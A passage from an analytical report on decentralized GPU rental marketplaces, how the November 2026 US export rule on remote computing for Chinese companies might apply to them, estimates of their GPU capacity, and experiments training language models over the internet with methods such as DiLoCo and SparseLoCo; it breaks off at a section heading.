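Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked, including through digital links, to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS might count them together, and it identifies the method of counting as a subject for public comments. It addresses operators that run all of their own sites and does not discuss marketplaces.

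On that description, a shared website is probably not enough. Two Vast.ai hosts appear in the same search results and take payment through the same company, but neither normally holds a copy of the other's data or takes over its work when it is busy. Akash's hosts compete for each job, which is close to the opposite of operating as a unified whole. io.net is a harder case because its software assigns customers to machines, which a regulator could call balancing workloads.

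The renter may also link the sites. To train one model on 100 sites, the renter would usually put a copy of the model on each and have the copies exchange results. During the run, the machines would share a workload and replicate data over digital links, much as the description requires. But the hosts would not have created the network, might not know about one another, and would be linked only until the job ended. BIS could say that such sites count while the run lasts, or it could limit the term to facilities that an operator has designed to work together. The second option seems the more natural reading of "data centers".

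It is also unclear whether a spare room with two graphics cards counts as a data center. The rule is much simpler for the many Vast.ai hosts that operate from professional facilities. A host with 1,000 H100s in one building in Norway exceeds the threshold on its own, whether or not it lists the machines on a marketplace.

It is also unclear whether BIS would add different customers' computing together. BIS describes the license requirement in terms of computing for "an entity", but its account of later changes in use refers to "companies". Wiley uses the singular and Morrison Foerster the plural. If BIS counts the total for all covered customers, a marketplace that it treated as a single linked site could pass the threshold with 760 small Chinese startups renting one H100 each. The marketplace would also need to know the parent company of every small renter. If BIS counts each customer separately,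 the marketplace could concentrate on its few largest accounts.

### Knowledge when nobody asks for a name

The license requirement depends on knowledge, which Morrison Foerster says the parties must have at the time of the transaction. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly likely, and regulators can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids finding out. A marketplace therefore cannot safely ignore a renter who registers with a Beijing company's email address and asks for 1,000 GPUs.

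The case is harder when a renter gives no such hint. BIS has long told exporters that they need not check what a customer tells them unless there are warning signs or the regulations expressly require it. Under that guidance alone, a platform that had never asked renters for their names could argue that it had not avoided any information, because it treated all renters alike.

The new rule weakens this argument. In its summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security says that data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters "are required to perform robust due diligence on their customers", including on direct or indirect ownership from the covered countries. If this is an express requirement, a data center that does not ask who owns its customer could be in breach even if it suspects nothing. If the sentence only describes how a careful company would avoid acquiring guilty knowledge,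 failing to ask is a risk but not in itself a breach. The summary does not list marketplaces, although many of their larger hosts are data centers.

The information about a large rental is also spread over several parties:

| Party | What it would know about the 800-GPU rental | What it would probably not know |
|---|---|---|
| A Vast.ai host | Its own eight GPUs; the renter's network address | The renter's name and total use |
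| Vast.ai | The total, if the renter uses one account; payment and contact details | The renter's ultimate parent |
| An Akash host, with a wallet user | Its own eight GPUs; wallet and network addresses | The renter's name |
| Akash's public ledger | Every lease under the same wallet | Who controls the wallet |

Vast.ai is the only party in the table that could easily match the size of a rental with the renter's parent company. It already knows the size, and it could ask for the parent company's name. Asking only when a rental is near the threshold would affect few customers. At the assumed $2 per GPU per hour, 760 H100s cost about $36,500 a day, so checking company records would add almost nothing to the cost of the sale.

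On Akash, anyone can add up the leases that belong to one wallet, so each host could discover that its eight GPUs were part of a much larger order. The law is unsettled on whether a host has to check. A regulator might say that a professional data center is avoiding the facts if it never reads a public ledger that lists its own leases, but it would be harsh to say the same of someone with one computer at home.

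The platforms' sanctions declarations offer little help, because the United States has no general embargo on China. A company headquartered in Shanghai could truthfully accept even SF Compute's terms unless it was on a US restricted list.

The Brisbane deal would be a simpler test case than a marketplace rental because all the servers were in one data center. The only dispute would be over knowledge, and an anonymous contract for a cluster that large would now look much like deliberate avoidance of it.

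Even the legality of older deals is less certain than it appeared. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS makes significant but contestable assertions in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely. Wiley finds that the rule materially narrows the old position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it.

### Who would need the license

If the 100 hosts did count as linked, somebody would have to apply for a license. BIS names the data center's owner or operator, or another party making the transfer, as the applicant. The host owns and runs the machine, so it is the most natural applicant. But a host with eight GPUs has no way to apply for a license that covers 800, and it would not know which other hosts to include. Vast.ai could prepare such an application, but it does not own the chips and could argue that it only introduces the two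 sides and handles the money.

That argument would not protect a marketplace that knew what was happening. Older provisions of the export regulations forbid aiding a violation, or financing, servicing or otherwise dealing in an item with knowledge that a violation is about to occur. A company-run platform that saw a covered customer pass the threshold and kept billing would risk liability even if the hosts were responsible for the license. When a renter uses Akash with a wallet, only the hosts are in that position.

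The location of the GPUs may matter more than any of this. BIS refers to data centers "wherever located" in one passage and to "overseas data centers" in others, but every version of the requirement needs an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, which the regulations define as a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country. A card that a host bought and installed in Texas has not been exported or reexported, and renting it out does not transfer it within a foreign country. On a plain reading, a US host could rent 1,000 domestically bought H100s to a Chinese company without a license under this rule. Sanctions and the older controls on weapons and military intelligence would still apply. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department close this gap because it covers the foreign user's access rather than the movement of the chip.

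### First responses

The clearest effects so far are on conventional suppliers. Companies that sell Nvidia chips have reportedly told neoclouds, which specialize in renting out AI computing, that they will not supply GPUs if any of the capacity goes to Chinese companies. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relays this from a CNBC report based on two unnamed sources. This condition is stricter than the law, which allows rentals below the threshold, and than Nvidia's earlier policy of refusing customers that rented more than half their GPUs to Chinese firms.

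Such a condition could affect marketplaces sooner than the rule. A data center that has promised its seller not to serve Chinese customers cannot be sure of keeping that promise on a platform that hides renters' names. It would have to stop listing its machines there or persuade the platform to screen renters. The condition would not affect hobbyists who buy a graphics card in a shop.

According to Stan, thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips have gone on sale since the rule took effect, many originally intended for data centers with Chinese customers, and B300 rental prices fell about 7 percent in a month. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled AI cloud business. If demand stays weak, more data centers may list idle GPUs on marketplaces, which would make large rental orders there easier to fill.

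On December 6, 2026, EconoTimes' *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules* reported that Bitdeer, the cloud company whose KYC process SemiAnalysis's reviewers had been unable to get through, had blocked connections from network addresses in the arms-embargoed countries and strengthened its reviews of all customers. Bitdeer cited US export rules in general, so the November rule may not be the only reason. The address block would not stop a Chinese company's Singapore office, but it would stop a French company's engineer in Shanghai, whom the rule does not cover. The stronger customer reviews suit the rule better because its test depends on ownership.

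Vast.ai, Akash, io.net and Render do not appear to have announced any change in response to the rule by early December 2026. This is weak evidence about what they intend, because the rule had taken effect less than three weeks earlier. They may have no customer near the threshold, or they may be waiting to see whether BIS explains how the rule applies to them.

### Duties under other laws

European law requires marketplaces to collect more information about hosts than about renters. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform where consumers can buy from businesses must collect each business's name, contact details, payment account and identity document or electronic equivalent before the business may sell. On a GPU marketplace, those businesses are the hosts. Platforms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in yearly turnover are generally exempt from this rule.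 The act also requires hosting services of any size to let people report illegal content, which would give the victim of an abusive job a formal way to report it to the platform.

The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity defines cloud computing to include resources spread over several locations, which fits a company-run marketplace well. It requires medium-sized and large providers to manage security risks and report serious incidents, but not to identify customers. The EU's AI Act places its duties for large models on the companies that develop them, and renting out the chips does not make a marketplace a developer.

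In October 2025 the EU added AI and high-performance computing to the services it restricts under its Russia sanctions, so a host in Germany has to consider where its renter is based as well as whether the renter is on a sanctions list. British sanctions law applies to UK hosts and platforms in much the same way as the US version, and since June 2022 the UK Treasury has been able to impose civil fines without proving that a company knew or suspected it was in breach. The UK's 2018 network-security regulations require medium-sized and large cloud providers to register and protect their systems, but do not require them to identify their renters.

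In the United States, companies that offer computing or storage to the public must report apparent child sexual abuse material once they actually know of it, but they have no duty to search for it. A marketplace whose hosts run encrypted jobs for unnamed renters would seldom learn enough to be required to report.

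## How many GPUs the marketplaces have

Marketplaces count their GPUs differently, so comparing their totals directly means little. In spring 2026, io.net had about 327,000 registered GPUs and Akash had a few hundred, but only about 6,700 of io.net's were active and verified on a typical day. Vast.ai advertised more than 20,000 GPUs in October 2026 without saying how it counts them.

For training, the total also matters less than how many identical chips with fast connections one renter can get in one place. An ordinary marketplace listing usually has eight.

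### From announced to rented

The loosest counts include hardware that nobody has bought yet. *Decentralized GPU Networks 2026* (Noda, 2026) reports that Akash planned to acquire about 7,200 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by selling securities called Starbonds. Own Your Mind's *Akash Network* puts the offering at $75 million, or about $10,400 per chip. Even the older H100 costs about $31,000 new (Narahari, 2026, *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*), so Starbonds alone could not have paid for 7,200 GB200s.

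A registered GPU does at least have an entry in the platform's records, but its owner may have left long ago. io.net shows how much a count can shrink from there:

| Stage | io.net's GPUs | What puts a GPU in the count |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | About 327,000 | An owner has connected it at some point |
| Cluster-ready | "Tens of thousands" | It has passed io.net's hardware test, whether rented or idle |
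| Verified and active | About 6,720 a day | It has recently shown that it is online and working |
| Rented | No published count; perhaps 740 to 4,100 | A customer is paying for it |

The first and third figures come from Own Your Mind's review of io.net in spring 2026. The second is io.net's own, reported by Yellow, a cryptocurrency news site. Only about 2 percent of the registered GPUs were active and verified each day. The review links the gap to the Sybil attack of 2024, but many genuine GPUs would drop out too. io.net accepts Nvidia cards with as little as 4 gigabytes of memory, and a gaming computer that joined for one week could remain on the register. The review also uses "verified" loosely, applying it in another passage to all 327,000 GPUs.

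The last row is an estimate based on io.net's income. Bitcoin Partner's *Research new era for tokenomics* (2026) puts the network's earnings at about $35,000 to $36,000 a day since March 2026. That would pay for about 740 H100s running around the clock at $2 per GPU-hour, or about 4,100 gaming cards at 36 cents per GPU-hour, a typical price for an RTX 4090 on Akash.

Demand may be lower than that. Solana Compass reports that Own Your Mind checked io.net's blockchain records in June 2026 and found that customer purchases came to about 3 percent of what suppliers received. Some large customers may pay in ways that these records miss. The same month, io.net announced in *io.net to Burn Up to 12M Tokens as Network Closes $8M Deal* (2026) that it had an $8 million contract with one company. If the contract covers one year at $2 per GPU-hour, it would pay for about 460 GPUs running continuously.

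io.net's older figures also suggest mostly cheap hardware. The company reported 7.1 million compute hours for January 2025 and revenue of $5.7 million for that quarter. If February and March were like January, customers paid about 27 cents per hour. H100s cost several times as much, so most of those hours probably came from gaming cards, or from ordinary processors if io.net counted them.

### Akash

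Akash is easier to check because its leases are on a public ledger. TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value* summarizes a report by Messari, a cryptocurrency research firm, on the first quarter of 2026. On average, the network had 334 GPUs from 58 hosts, and renters were using 84 of those GPUs. Capacity had fallen 57.5 percent in one quarter, from about 786 GPUs. Lease revenue fell 45 percent, to $253,250, although the number of new leases rose.

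A later count fits these averages. In May 2026, Akash's dashboard showed 61 hosts and 217 available GPUs, according to AMBCrypto's *Akash AI model fuels AKT's 17% rally* (2026). If "available" meant idle and renters were still using about 84 GPUs, Akash would have had about 300 GPUs in total.

Published figures for the share of Akash's GPUs in use vary widely. Dividing 84 by 334 gives 25 percent, but Messari's figure for the same quarter is 33.7 percent. Messari may have averaged each day's percentage, which can give a different result from dividing one average by another. Akash Network reported an average of 60 percent for 2025, and Noda gives more than 80 percent heading into 2026. Noda's article also puts compute spending on Akash at $3.36 million a month, but Akash reported $3.15 million for the whole of 2025. The article's monthly figure is probably a yearly one, so its other numbers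 may also be unreliable.

Revenue supports the low count. If renters used 84 GPUs throughout the quarter, they paid about $1.40 per GPU-hour, which is between Akash's prices for gaming cards and for H100s. The actual rate is somewhat lower, because some of the money paid for jobs without GPUs. At Akash's November 2026 price of $2.73 per hour for an H100, the network's lease revenue for the quarter would have paid for about 43 H100s running continuously.

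Akash has had few data-center chips for most of its history. Fierce Electronics' *Akash is an Airbnb for GPUs* reported 49 H100s of one type and up to eight of another on April 1, 2024. Kembery noted 85 A100s that year, with a combined peak speed of about 27 H100s. By September 2025, SemiAnalysis reviewers could not rent any H100 or H200 there. *Akash Network*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, describes waiting a few hours for a bid on a single RTX 4090 and then giving up, although Akash claimed 64 active hosts.

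H100s were available on Akash again by late 2026. Akash's *GPU Rental Pricing* lists average prices for H100s and A100s as of November 25, based on recent bids. It has no prices for Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 chips. The averages give more weight to hosts with more GPUs, but the page doesn't include the number of hosts or GPUs, so an average could be based on one host with eight H100s or several with hundreds.

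### Vast.ai, Render and Aethir

Vast.ai is probably the largest of the four main platforms by working GPUs, but outsiders cannot check its total. Its home page, *Rent GPUs*, advertises more than 20,000 GPUs of at least 68 types in more than 40 data centers. The company records how many GPUs of each model are on offer and rented, and where they are, but only hosts can see this information, according to *Market metrics*, part of Vast.ai's documentation.

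*Hardware & Tiers* (2026), one person's online guide to Vast.ai, suggests that about 50 percent of listings are consumer cards, 35 percent are A100s and H100s, and 5 percent are H200s and B200s. The guide calls this mix illustrative. If 20,000 GPUs followed it, about 8,000 would be data-center chips, including 1,000 H200s and B200s.

Those shares also allow a crude estimate of total computing speed. Suppose that the A100s and H100s are split evenly, as are the H200s and B200s, and that every other card is as fast as an RTX 4090. Vast.ai's GPUs would then have the combined peak speed of about 10,000 H100s. The real figure could easily be half that, because many consumer cards are slower than an RTX 4090.

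Vast.ai's revenue does not narrow this down. The same guide mentions public estimates in the eight figures per year, which the company has not confirmed. At an average of $1 per GPU-hour, that would equal about 1,100 to 11,400 GPUs in constant use.

Noda puts Render's output at about 1.5 million frames a month but gives no number of GPUs. Rendering them would take about 350 GPUs running continuously if each frame took one GPU ten minutes, or about 2,100 if each took an hour. Complex film scenes can take much longer than simple animations, and the frame count does not cover AI jobs on Dispersed.

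Aethir, which rents out GPUs for AI and for streaming video games, reported much higher revenue than Akash or io.net. Noda puts it at nearly $40 million a quarter in 2025, with more than 1.4 billion compute hours delivered in total. These numbers are hard to reconcile if the hours are on data-center GPUs, because at that rate Aethir would need almost nine years to collect even $1 for each hour. The revenue is more informative, and at $2 per GPU-hour it would pay for about 9,100 GPUs rented continuously.

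| Platform | GPUs | Data-center chips | Share in use | Revenue | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai | More than 20,000, by its own count | Perhaps 8,000 | Visible only to hosts | Unconfirmed; eight figures a year | May to October 2026 |
| Akash | 334 | Some A100s and H100s | 25 to 34 percent | $253,250 a quarter | First quarter of 2026; chips November 2026 |
| io.net | About 6,720 verified and active | Unknown | Unknown | $35,000 to $36,000 a day | Spring 2026 |
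| Render | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; 1.5 million frames a month | Early 2026 |
| Aethir | Unknown; revenue would pay for about 9,100 | Unknown | Unknown | Nearly $40 million a quarter | 2025 |

### The largest cluster one renter can take

For training by the usual methods, the connections between GPUs matter almost as much as the chips. Inside a good server, eight GPUs share a very fast link called NVLink. Data centers typically connect servers with InfiniBand or similar networks, which can carry about 400 gigabits per second for each H100. Akash's official audit requires a 500-megabit internet connection, which is 800 times slower.

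Ordinary listings on Vast.ai offer one machine at a time. In June 2026, the cheapest Vast.ai machine with eight H100s cost about $15.44 an hour, or $1.93 per GPU, according to the price tracker *Cheapest 8xH100 node per hour* (2026). Renting it for 30 days would cost about $11,100, compared with about $15,700 for the same number of H100s at Akash's November price.

A customer can rent many such machines, perhaps in the same data center, but the listings do not guarantee a fast network between them. Nanos and colleagues found in 2025 that Vast.ai's reliance on containers prevented customers from using the standard software for coordinating a job across several machines. The word "cluster" can also mislead. DEXTools' *What Is io.net?* (2026) describes how io.net's software runs one job on thousands of GPUs in dozens of places, with dozens of owners, but those GPUs still have to communicate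 over the internet.

Vast.ai and Akash offer larger GPU clusters with InfiniBand, but not through their ordinary listings. Vast.ai's dedicated clusters were available only on request when SemiAnalysis reviewed it, and Akash quotes a custom price for reserved clusters. A customer for either has to deal with a person or firm that knows the size of the order, which is much closer to buying from a conventional cloud.

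Some ordinary clouds let customers order larger clusters without speaking to anyone:

| Supplier | Largest self-service set with fast links | Price per GPU-hour | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai | 8 H100s, in one machine | $1.93 | June 2026 |
| Akash | 8 H100s, in one machine | $2.73 | November 2026 |
| RunPod | 64 H100s or H200s | Not stated | Undated |
| Verda | 144 B300s | $11.69 | Undated |

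RunPod offers more than 10,000 GPUs, but only by reservation. Its self-service limit is 64, about one-twelfth of the 760 H100s at which the November 2026 export rule begins to apply. Verda promises a cluster in about 20 minutes (*Instant GPU clusters*). Renting all 144 B300s would cost roughly $1,680 an hour, or $1.2 million for 30 days.

An advertised maximum may not be available on a particular day. In early 2026, on-demand GPUs of every type were sold out, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Even 64 H100s or H200s were hard to find, and half the suppliers SemiAnalysis asked had none. CCIR's *Availability Observatory* (2026) tracked 292 combinations of chip and region at 19 GPU clouds, and on May 3 only 48 of those combinations were available.

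The shortage may also explain why Akash lost so much capacity while demand for AI chips was booming. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis figures that Narahari cites. An owner who can sign a customer for a year at that price has less reason to wait for bids on a marketplace.

### Data centers and homes

Professional operators probably supply most of the computing power, though marketplaces often mention idle gaming computers in bedrooms. In October 2024, *Amid an A.I. Chip Shortage, the GPU Rental Market Is Booming* (2024) counted 109 groups of GPUs on Vast.ai, in data centers and "in some cases, the owners' garages". *The Supply Side*, from the same online guide as the breakdown of Vast.ai's listings, describes hosts ranging from hobbyists with one to four GPUs to former cryptocurrency miners and operators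 of whole fleets.

Vast.ai's numbers imply that hobbyists own only a small share of its GPUs. Even if its "hundreds of hosts" were 999 people with four GPUs each, they would supply fewer than 4,000 of its 20,000 GPUs, and larger operators would have to supply at least 80 percent. Some of those operators could be miners with a warehouse rather than certified data centers, so the exact professional share can't be calculated from these numbers.

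Home hosts are least likely to have the chips that are most useful for training. A server with eight H100s costs $250,000 to $320,000, according to Narahari, and can draw about 10 kilowatts, which is more than a normal household circuit can supply. A home host is much more likely to have one or two gaming cards.

Akash historically relied mostly on data-center operators, although its average host in early 2026 had fewer than six GPUs. Homenode opened only in February 2026 (Akash, 2026), and there are no figures on how many home hosts have joined.

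This matters for oversight because a data center is run by an identifiable firm, with a lease, a large electricity contract and usually a company registration. A regulator could find that firm and require it to keep records even if the marketplace had no central operator, though the firm would still know only what the platform and the renter told it. Home hosts would be far harder to regulate individually, but exempting them would leave out relatively little of the computing power suitable for large training runs.

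### Machines on more than one platform

Adding the platforms' totals together would count some machines twice. GPU.net, another marketplace, advertised 121,000 GPUs from 42 suppliers in 2025. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *GPU.net* that they got a booking error whenever they tried to rent the faster type of H100 or an H200 from the marketplace. They rented two other machines and found that one was in a Montreal data center belonging to NexGen Cloud and the other was in a Melbourne data center belonging to Sharon AI. NexGen Cloud also rents out GPUs through its own service, Hyperstack, so the same machine could appear in both GPU.net's and Hyperstack's counts.

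Platforms have also combined their hardware. CoinMarketCap's *What Is IO.NET?* reports that io.net added 2,000 GPUs from Render and Filecoin, a data-storage network, when it had almost 19,000 tested GPUs of its own. A host who lists the same GPU on two platforms can normally rent it to only one customer at a time. There is no public register of serial numbers that an outsider could use to remove these duplicates from a combined count.

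Totals also do not show how many GPUs a single customer could get. Once a customer had rented the cheapest 1,000 H100s, only more expensive ones would be left, and some hosts would probably raise their prices when they noticed the demand. Other hosts might leave before a month-long job ended. A marketplace can also have more capacity than its public listings show, because its sales staff can arrange private deals with data centers.

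### Comparison with the largest owners

The marketplaces are small compared with large AI clusters, even by generous estimates. If Vast.ai's GPUs are equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, they have about one-eighth of the peak speed of the 36,000 B200s that ByteDance arranged to use in Malaysia. xAI's Colossus 1, a cluster in Memphis, had about 200,000 GPUs in 2025. By late 2026 it was no longer among the very newest clusters, and its owner has leased it to Anthropic since May 2026, according to the State of AI Report (2026).

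Estimates of how many AI chips the world has are also uncertain. In *GPU Clusters*, Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) list more than 500 large facilities but estimate that these represented only 10 to 20 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance as of March 2025. State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026) separates deployed chips from those that companies are still installing or have only announced, and counts each chip under its owner so that leased chips aren't counted twice, but its figures for large companies are best estimates.

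Nvidia's sales give a simpler minimum for the total number of AI chips. The company said in October 2025 that it had shipped about 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. Vast.ai's estimated capacity would equal about 0.25 percent of those, and a smaller share if the total included the newer Blackwell chips or processors from Google and Amazon.

Revenue gives a similar picture and does not depend on how machines are counted. Yellow's *AI Compute Demand Is Outpacing Supply, And Crypto Networks Are Stepping In* estimates the combined revenue of decentralized GPU networks at $200 million a year in early 2026, or $50 million a quarter. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, took in $2.58 billion in the second quarter, according to Fortune's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold out capacity as revenue more than doubles* (2026). That is about 50 times the networks'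 combined quarterly revenue and roughly 10,000 times Akash's lease revenue in the previous quarter.

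## Experiments in training models over the internet

Renting several hundred GPUs on a marketplace usually means renting dozens of separate machines connected only by the internet. Such machines used to be almost useless for training one large model because they would have spent most of their time waiting for data. Since 2023, researchers have greatly reduced how much the machines need to communicate, and several groups have trained models on machines in different cities or countries. These runs test the training method rather than the marketplaces, and their published results do not credit Vast.ai, Akash, io.net or Render with supplying the GPUs.

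### Why ordinary training needs fast links

A model consists of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. In each training step, the software measures the model's errors on a batch of text and calculates the gradient, the set of changes to the weights that should reduce those errors. To use many GPUs at once, engineers usually give each group of GPUs a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch. The groups must average their gradients after every step, or their copies will become different. The gradient has one number per weight, so groups training a model with 10 billion weights must each share 10 billion numbers at every step.

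A home connection is thousands of times slower than the NVLink and InfiniBand links in a data center. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one exchange over a home connection would take tens of minutes, while a whole training step in a data center can take less than a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that training a model of 671 billion weights this way would take 5,000 years.

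Very large models do not fit on one GPU, so engineers split the layers across several machines. This creates more traffic because the machines have to pass intermediate results back and forth for every piece of text.

Ordinary training also relies on machines rarely dropping out. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. A company that owns its cluster can replace the faulty machine and restart from a saved copy of the model. On the internet, machines may drop out every few minutes, and a run that restarted each time would make little progress.

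### Sending only the net change

DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, is the basis of most low-communication training. Each group of GPUs works alone for many steps before it contacts the others:

1. All groups start a round with the same weights.
2. Each group takes a fixed number of ordinary training steps on its own data.
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the starting weights and sends the difference.
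4. An outer step averages the differences and applies the result to the shared weights.

If there are *R* groups and each takes *H* steps, the rule for round *t* is:

$$\Delta_r = \theta^{(t)} - \theta_r^{(t,H)} \qquad\qquad \theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Delta_r$$

θ stands for the weights, Δ for one group's net change, and α for the size of the outer step. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 and two groups move it to 0.46 and 0.48. These reductions of 0.04 and 0.02 average 0.03, so with α = 1 the new shared weight is 0.47. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries part of the changes from previous rounds into the next round.

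Exchanging data less often leaves the GPUs more time to train. A model with 10 billion weights, sent at one byte each, comes to 10 gigabytes, or 80 gigabits, which takes 80 seconds to send at 1 gigabit per second. INTELLECT-1, a model of this size from the startup Prime Intellect, trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges, so an 80-second pause for each exchange would take up about 3 percent of the time. Those 38 minutes contained 100 training steps of about 23 seconds each. If the groups had exchanged 10 gigabytes after every step, the GPUs would have been working only 22 percent of the time.

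INTELLECT-1's exchanges averaged 8.3 minutes, so its GPUs were computing about 82 percent of the time. The simple calculation underestimates the exchange time, partly because the usual way of averaging moves about twice as much data over each connection. Long-distance links also vary in speed, and every machine has to wait for the slowest link.

The longer groups wait between exchanges, the further their copies drift apart and the worse the averaged model gets, so later methods send less data each time. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes one called SparseLoCo, in which each group sends only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes and rounds each of them to two bits. This makes the message more than 146 times smaller. The group saves most of what it left out and adds it to the next round's changes, so a small but persistent change eventually gets sent.

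DiLoCo and SparseLoCo reduce traffic between groups, but each group must still hold and train the entire model. By a common rule of thumb, training needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, enough for about 40 billion weights, or more if the software moves some data out of the GPUs. The eight-GPU machines that marketplaces list are thus a natural size for a group, while a single gaming card has far too little memory for a large model.

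### The main runs

Volunteers had pooled their computers for training before DiLoCo. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) recounts one early run that took 22 days on consumer hardware and would have taken over three months on a server with eight V100s, an older data-center chip. Those models were small. The main runs since then differ in size and in what their organizers wanted to prove:

| Run | Weights | Training tokens | Total FLOP | GPUs at one time | Who could join |
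|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s | Approved participants |
| Psyche Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Unknown | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | About 135 B200s whose work counted | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Pluralis-8B (May to June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | About 60 contributors' GPUs and 44 of the company's | Anyone with suitable hardware, up to a limit |
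| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | Unknown | Unknown | 48 A100s | Unknown |

Pluralis measured its own total FLOP. The other totals are estimates based on the standard approximation of six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word).

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on up to 14 servers, with eight H100s each. Nous Research, another startup, built the Psyche network and used it for Consilience. Its training method, DeMo, exchanges information at every step but compresses it heavily. Lidin and colleagues tested both models against others under the same conditions. The scores below are percentages of correct answers:

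| Model | Where it trained | Total FLOP | MMLU (general knowledge) | ARC-Challenge (science) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | One cluster | 8.4 × 10²² | 41.7 | 45.1 | 76.2 |
| Psyche Consilience | Internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
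| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

INTELLECT-1 did somewhat worse than Meta's Llama 2 7B, which had fewer weights but trained on twice as much text. Consilience scored poorly on MMLU for its size. Guessing would score about 25, since each question has four possible answers. Consilience's score is for a checkpoint from the first Psyche run, and it does not separate the effect of slow links from that of the data or the training recipe.

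Covenant-72B is much stronger evidence that the method works. It roughly matched Llama 2 and K2, two conventionally trained models of similar size, with less computing than either. The comparison slightly favors Covenant-72B because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Covenant-72B had better training data, including a final stage with many examples of instructions and answers. After further tuning for conversation, it scored 63.9 percent on school mathematics, well below the 79.0 percent scored by the equivalent version of K2. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, calls it a model that people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024 but that looks a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

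It was also small compared with what the clusters in the reported export cases could do. The Brisbane cluster, with about 2,400 H100s, could have done the same number of operations in about six days.

### How much speed the internet costs

Covenant-72B's servers trained for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds communicating, so they were computing 94.5 percent of the time. That figure accounts only for the pauses, not for how fast the chips ran between them. In each 20-minute period, a server with eight B200s processed about 11.8 million tokens, which works out to roughly 24 percent of the chips' peak speed. A well-tuned cluster might reach 40 percent. The slow links may not explain this difference, since the servers also had to move data in and out of GPU memory to fit such a large model.

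The connection speeds that Lidin and colleagues report also need correcting. They give limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. But even with their compression, each server had to download about 2 gigabytes from each of 19 others, which would take ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. The reported 70 seconds fits 500 mega*bytes* per second, which is eight times as fast, so they probably wrote the wrong unit. Professional data centers have connections that fast, but very few homes do.

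### Splitting the model across gaming cards

Covenant-72B required every participant to have at least eight B200s. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* puts the cost at about $50 an hour and argues that a run with this requirement is open in theory but that almost nobody can join. Macrocosmos is a competitor, but its argument is reasonable, because a permissionless network does not help someone with one RTX 4090 if taking part requires a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

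The alternative is to give each participant only a few of the model's layers. This requires a different way to reduce communication, because the machines must pass on intermediate results for every piece of text. The company Pluralis Research first tried this at scale with a model of 7.5 billion weights, using, by its own count, more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs. Its second run, Pluralis-8B, lasted from May 14 to June 23, 2026.

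Pluralis-8B had seven stages of four to six layers each. At every boundary between stages, one piece of text produced about 671 megabits of intermediate results, which would take more than three seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second connection. Pluralis designed the model so that these results always lie within a small set of directions, so a stage can describe them with about one-hundredth as many numbers. With this compression, a typical machine in the stages that contributors joined waited 139 milliseconds for data and computed for 276 milliseconds. Most of the waiting overlapped with computation, because the results for one piece of text can travel while the GPU works on another.

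Several machines held copies of each stage. To keep the copies similar, the machines averaged a different 5 percent of their weights every 20 steps while training continued, so each weight was averaged once every 400 steps.

The Pluralis-8B training run processed about 63 percent as many tokens per unit of peak computing power as a conventional H100 cluster training a model of similar size. Its final training error was slightly higher than that of a reference run in one cluster. The reference model used the same compressed design, so the gap reflects the effect of unreliable machines but not any harm from compression. Avraham and colleagues found no such harm in smaller experiments.

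Some researchers expect larger models to suit the internet better. Doubling a model's width doubles the data sent between stages but quadruples the computing within each stage, which leaves more time to send the data while the machines are working. The argument is sound for this traffic. But larger stages take longer to download when a machine joins, and adding stages means each piece of text must go through more transfers.

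Pluralis-8B needed only modest computing power. The GPUs in the run had a combined peak speed equal to that of about 40 H100s. Training took 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, which about 30 H100s could complete in 30 days at 40 percent of peak speed. Renting those H100s would cost about $43,000 at the assumed $2 per GPU-hour. Pluralis chose gaming cards as the hardest test of its software.

### Runs that claim to be larger

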